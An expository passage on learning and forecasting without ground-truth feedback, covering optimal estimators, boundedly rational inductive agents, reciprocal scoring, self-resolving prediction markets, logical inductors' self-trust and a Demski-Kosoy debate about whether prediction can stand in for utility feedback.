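The definition compares estimates with the truth, so it makes sense even if no proof ever arrives. But a learner without practice questions may be unable to find the optimal estimator. Kosoy proves that one exists for every problem if the program receives a short hint for each k, but the hint contains the best short program and may be impossible to compute. She also doubts that every mathematical sentence has a meaningful probability. Nobody can say how long it would take to settle a bet on whether odd perfect numbers exist, and the usual axioms of set theory can't settle the continuum hypothesis at all, but a logical inductor sets prices for both.

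An optimal estimator can also be completely wrong about any particular question if it is rare enough in the distribution. However, its estimates are calibrated under mild conditions. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also give nearly the same answers on average, whereas two logical inductors can disagree forever about an undecidable sentence.

### Rewards in every round

Bets that pay out immediately can also supply feedback. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent that, in each round, estimates its reward, chooses one of several options, and then sees the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. It learns nothing about the options it didn't choose.

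The agent considers a list of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for choosing it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following some of its recommendations, and the hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests, must fall without limit.

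Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment or the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The sure payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises that amount, so its record stays at zero and the agent may reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least the sure payment in each round. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too.

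The estimates now average at least 0.545, and by the first condition the agent must earn that much. With promises closer to 0.5, the required average approaches 0.55. To earn this, the agent must take the digit when the sure payment is 0.4 and take the sure payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Always taking the same option would earn 0.5 on average.

An agent that sees its rewards can again have something close to a regret guarantee, because it can compare each promise it tests with the reward it receives. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can always identify an option that yields a reward of at least some computable amount, the agent's average reward in the long run is at least the average of those amounts. The agent therefore can't keep doing worse than a hypothesis whose promises turn out to be true.

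Ordinary regret would require more, because it also counts the rewards the other options would have given, which can depend on the agent itself. In one of the paper's examples, the first option always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in that round and 0 otherwise. The table compares three agents that don't randomize.

| Share of rounds in which the agent takes 0.5 | Its average reward | Average reward of the better fixed option | Regret per round |
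|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

No such agent is consistent, and the one with the least regret earns half as much as the one that always takes 0.5. A boundedly rational inductive agent takes 0.5 in almost every round. An agent with a private source of randomness could make its regret per round approach zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require randomizing.

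The two standards can also lead to different behavior in games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Learners that minimize regret end up defecting, whereas two boundedly rational inductive agents can settle on cooperation, though the criterion doesn't guarantee this.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. The hypothesis with the highest bid determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its balance, but each gets a small allowance in every round, so even one with a bad record is eventually tested again. For example, hypothesis i might receive $1/(n i^2)$ in round n. The agent's estimates can then exceed its rewards by about 16 in total over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round. The agent needs only slightly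 more computing time than the hypotheses, whereas LIA has to search for prices, which is very slow.

But this guarantee also gives no useful time bound. With these allowances, the tenth hypothesis receives only about 0.1 in the first 10,000 rounds. If the winning bid is always 0.5, the hypothesis is first tested after about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds.

The theory also does not cover questions that are never answered, because every round ends with a reward. In the example with pi, something other than the agent must compute the billionth digit by about round 30. A bet on an undecidable sentence would never produce a reward. The criterion does not require the agent's estimates for related claims to be consistent with each other, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could ensure this.

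### Forecasts scored by other forecasts

Economists and psychologists have a similar problem with questions about the distant future, or about what would have happened under a different policy. *Reciprocal scoring* pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues informally that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

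*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. According to the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), 1,284 people took part in ten forecasting tasks. Reciprocal scoring produced slightly less accurate forecasts than payment based on the real outcomes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and both groups did better than a control group. In a second study, nobody could observe the outcome, so the study showed how to use the method but not whether the forecasts were right.

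Rewarding a forecaster for matching another forecaster can give her a reason to misreport her belief. Suppose two forecasters begin at 50 percent, and each privately sees a clue that is right 80 percent of the time. Her clue points to "yes", so she believes 80 percent. The other forecaster's clue will agree with hers with probability 0.68. His honest forecast will be 80 percent if it agrees and 20 percent if it doesn't, or about 61 percent on average. To match him, she should report about 61 percent instead of the 80 percent she believes.

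*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) scores each forecast against the forecast of someone who has seen it and knows more. For example, if the first forecaster reports 80 percent and the second believes her, his own evidence moves him to 94 percent with probability 0.68 and to 50 percent otherwise. His forecast is then 80 percent on average, which is what she believes.

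In their market, forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the final report r then takes the place of the truth. A forecaster who moved the market from q′ to q receives

$$r \ln\frac{q}{q'} + (1 - r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}.$$

For example, a forecaster who moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.167 if the final report is 0.8 and loses 0.257 if it is 0.3. The last k forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too few people report after them.

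The gap of k reports is necessary because a forecaster can influence the final report. The payment is higher when two forecasts agree near certainty than when they agree near 50 percent, so a forecaster may earn more by exaggerating. But the more independent clues the last forecaster has, the less one false report can sway her. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the possible influence shrinks exponentially with k, and they calculate how large k must be. If every clue is right 80 percent of the time, six later reports are enough.

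Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning no one gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all forecasters are rational Bayesians who care only about their average payment and start from the same probabilities. It also assumes that their clues are independent of one another given the true answer, that different clues lead to different beliefs, and that no clue is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

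This standard needs no answer, so it could in principle cover sentences that no proof ever settles. But honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same number, no one improves on the previous report, and everyone whose payment depends on the final report gets nothing. Everyone could also swap "yes" and "no" and, if the market opens at 50 percent, earn exactly what they would for honest reports.

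The assumptions also fit mathematics badly. Perfect Bayesians are logically omniscient, so they would have nothing to learn about a theorem. Real mathematicians don't have independent clues, since many rely on the same partial results and rules of thumb. If one of those is misleading, later forecasts will agree with earlier ones however many people take part.

### Trusting one's own later prices

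A logical inductor also treats later opinions as better informed, but the opinions are its own. In Section 4.12 of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences and every deferral function f,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\bigr] - P_n(\phi_n) \to 0.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the average that the inductor calculates on day n from its prices for sentences about its own later prices. If the inductor gives equal probability to a sentence's price being 90 cents or 30 cents on day f(n), its price for that sentence today must be about 60 cents. The *self-trust* theorem adds, roughly, that the inductor's price today for a sentence, conditional on the later price being above 70 cents, is at least about 70 cents.

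The honest forecaster's belief has the same relation to the final report, but for a different reason. She trusts the final report because she assumes that the others are honest and well informed. For the inductor, the relation follows from the criterion, since a trader could otherwise profit by trading now and reversing the trade later. Traders who wait for proofs also keep the later prices of decidable sentences consistent with the facts.

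Self-trust would be a poor standard on its own. A reasoner that knew it would assign a probability of 50% to every theorem in a sequence forever could trust its later probabilities completely. For undecidable sentences, a logical inductor's self-trust is not much more informative, because two inductors can disagree forever and both satisfy the self-trust theorem.

### Can predictions replace feedback on utility?

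An agent may also have no feedback on *utility*, the value of the results of its actions. Demski and Kosoy debated this case online in 2019. Kosoy had argued that accurate predictions are enough to judge a hypothesis and that logic has no separate role. Demski replied that the same reasoning would make prediction unnecessary, because an agent could score its strategies by reward alone. In his view, prediction helps because feedback on it is plentiful and good predictors tend to be useful for choosing actions.

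He thinks logic can help in the same way. An agent could practice on mathematical puzzles to reason better when it first meets a new situation. He wouldn't limit the puzzles to decidable ones, since any such limit might exclude useful practice.

Demski said that if an agent gets no feedback on reward, only its predictions can be scored, and he called this a dire situation for learning theory. Kosoy disagreed, because she had already studied agents that can find out about their utility, though sometimes only by giving something up. Only a utility that can never be observed would fall outside her theory, and she wasn't sure that this case was worth studying. Demski explained that he had been thinking of classical decision theory, which doesn't assume that utility is observable. He conceded that he should have said "reinforcement learning", the study of learning from rewards, instead of learning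 theory as a whole.

Kosoy then suggested including unobservable utility by measuring an AI system's regret against an ideal agent that knows everything the system's user knows. The system could learn what the user wants by communicating with them, which is another kind of feedback.

Some feedback of this kind is necessary. Suppose an agent knows that one button turns on a red light and another a green light but has no evidence about which color its user wants. It can predict the lights perfectly and still press the wrong button every time. Scoring its predictions can't reveal the mistake, just as no action helps in the hopeless cases of partial monitoring.

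Kosoy and Demski disagreed about logic. Kosoy said she could give models in which prediction helps an agent earn more, but knew of no such models for logic. Demski said he was still looking for the right notion of regret, and that logical induction had greatly improved his understanding of mathematical conjecture even though nobody could run it in practice. They also disagreed about agents that can read each other's programs. Kosoy would let a population of learners play one-shot games and learn from experience how to read programs, and she saw little reason to model them as proving theorems. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, takes the logical approach and presents logical induction as one answer. An agent could use the price that logical induction assigns to the sentence "my opponent cooperates" while it is still searching for a proof.

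Kosoy did accept that an agent can learn by reasoning before it acts, and she sketched a version without formal logic, called *Turing reinforcement learning*. The agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose a short program describes part of its environment. The agent can discover this program from relatively few observations, but the program runs too slowly to be useful. If a longer program gives the same results faster, the agent can use its idle time to learn that the two agree. It then needs far fewer observations than it would to learn the longer program directly from the environment.

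Kosoy hoped to prove a guarantee that counts observations and computations separately, but she described the idea as half-baked. The feedback would consist of observations, rewards and the results of finished computations. A program that runs forever would reach its time limit and return nothing.
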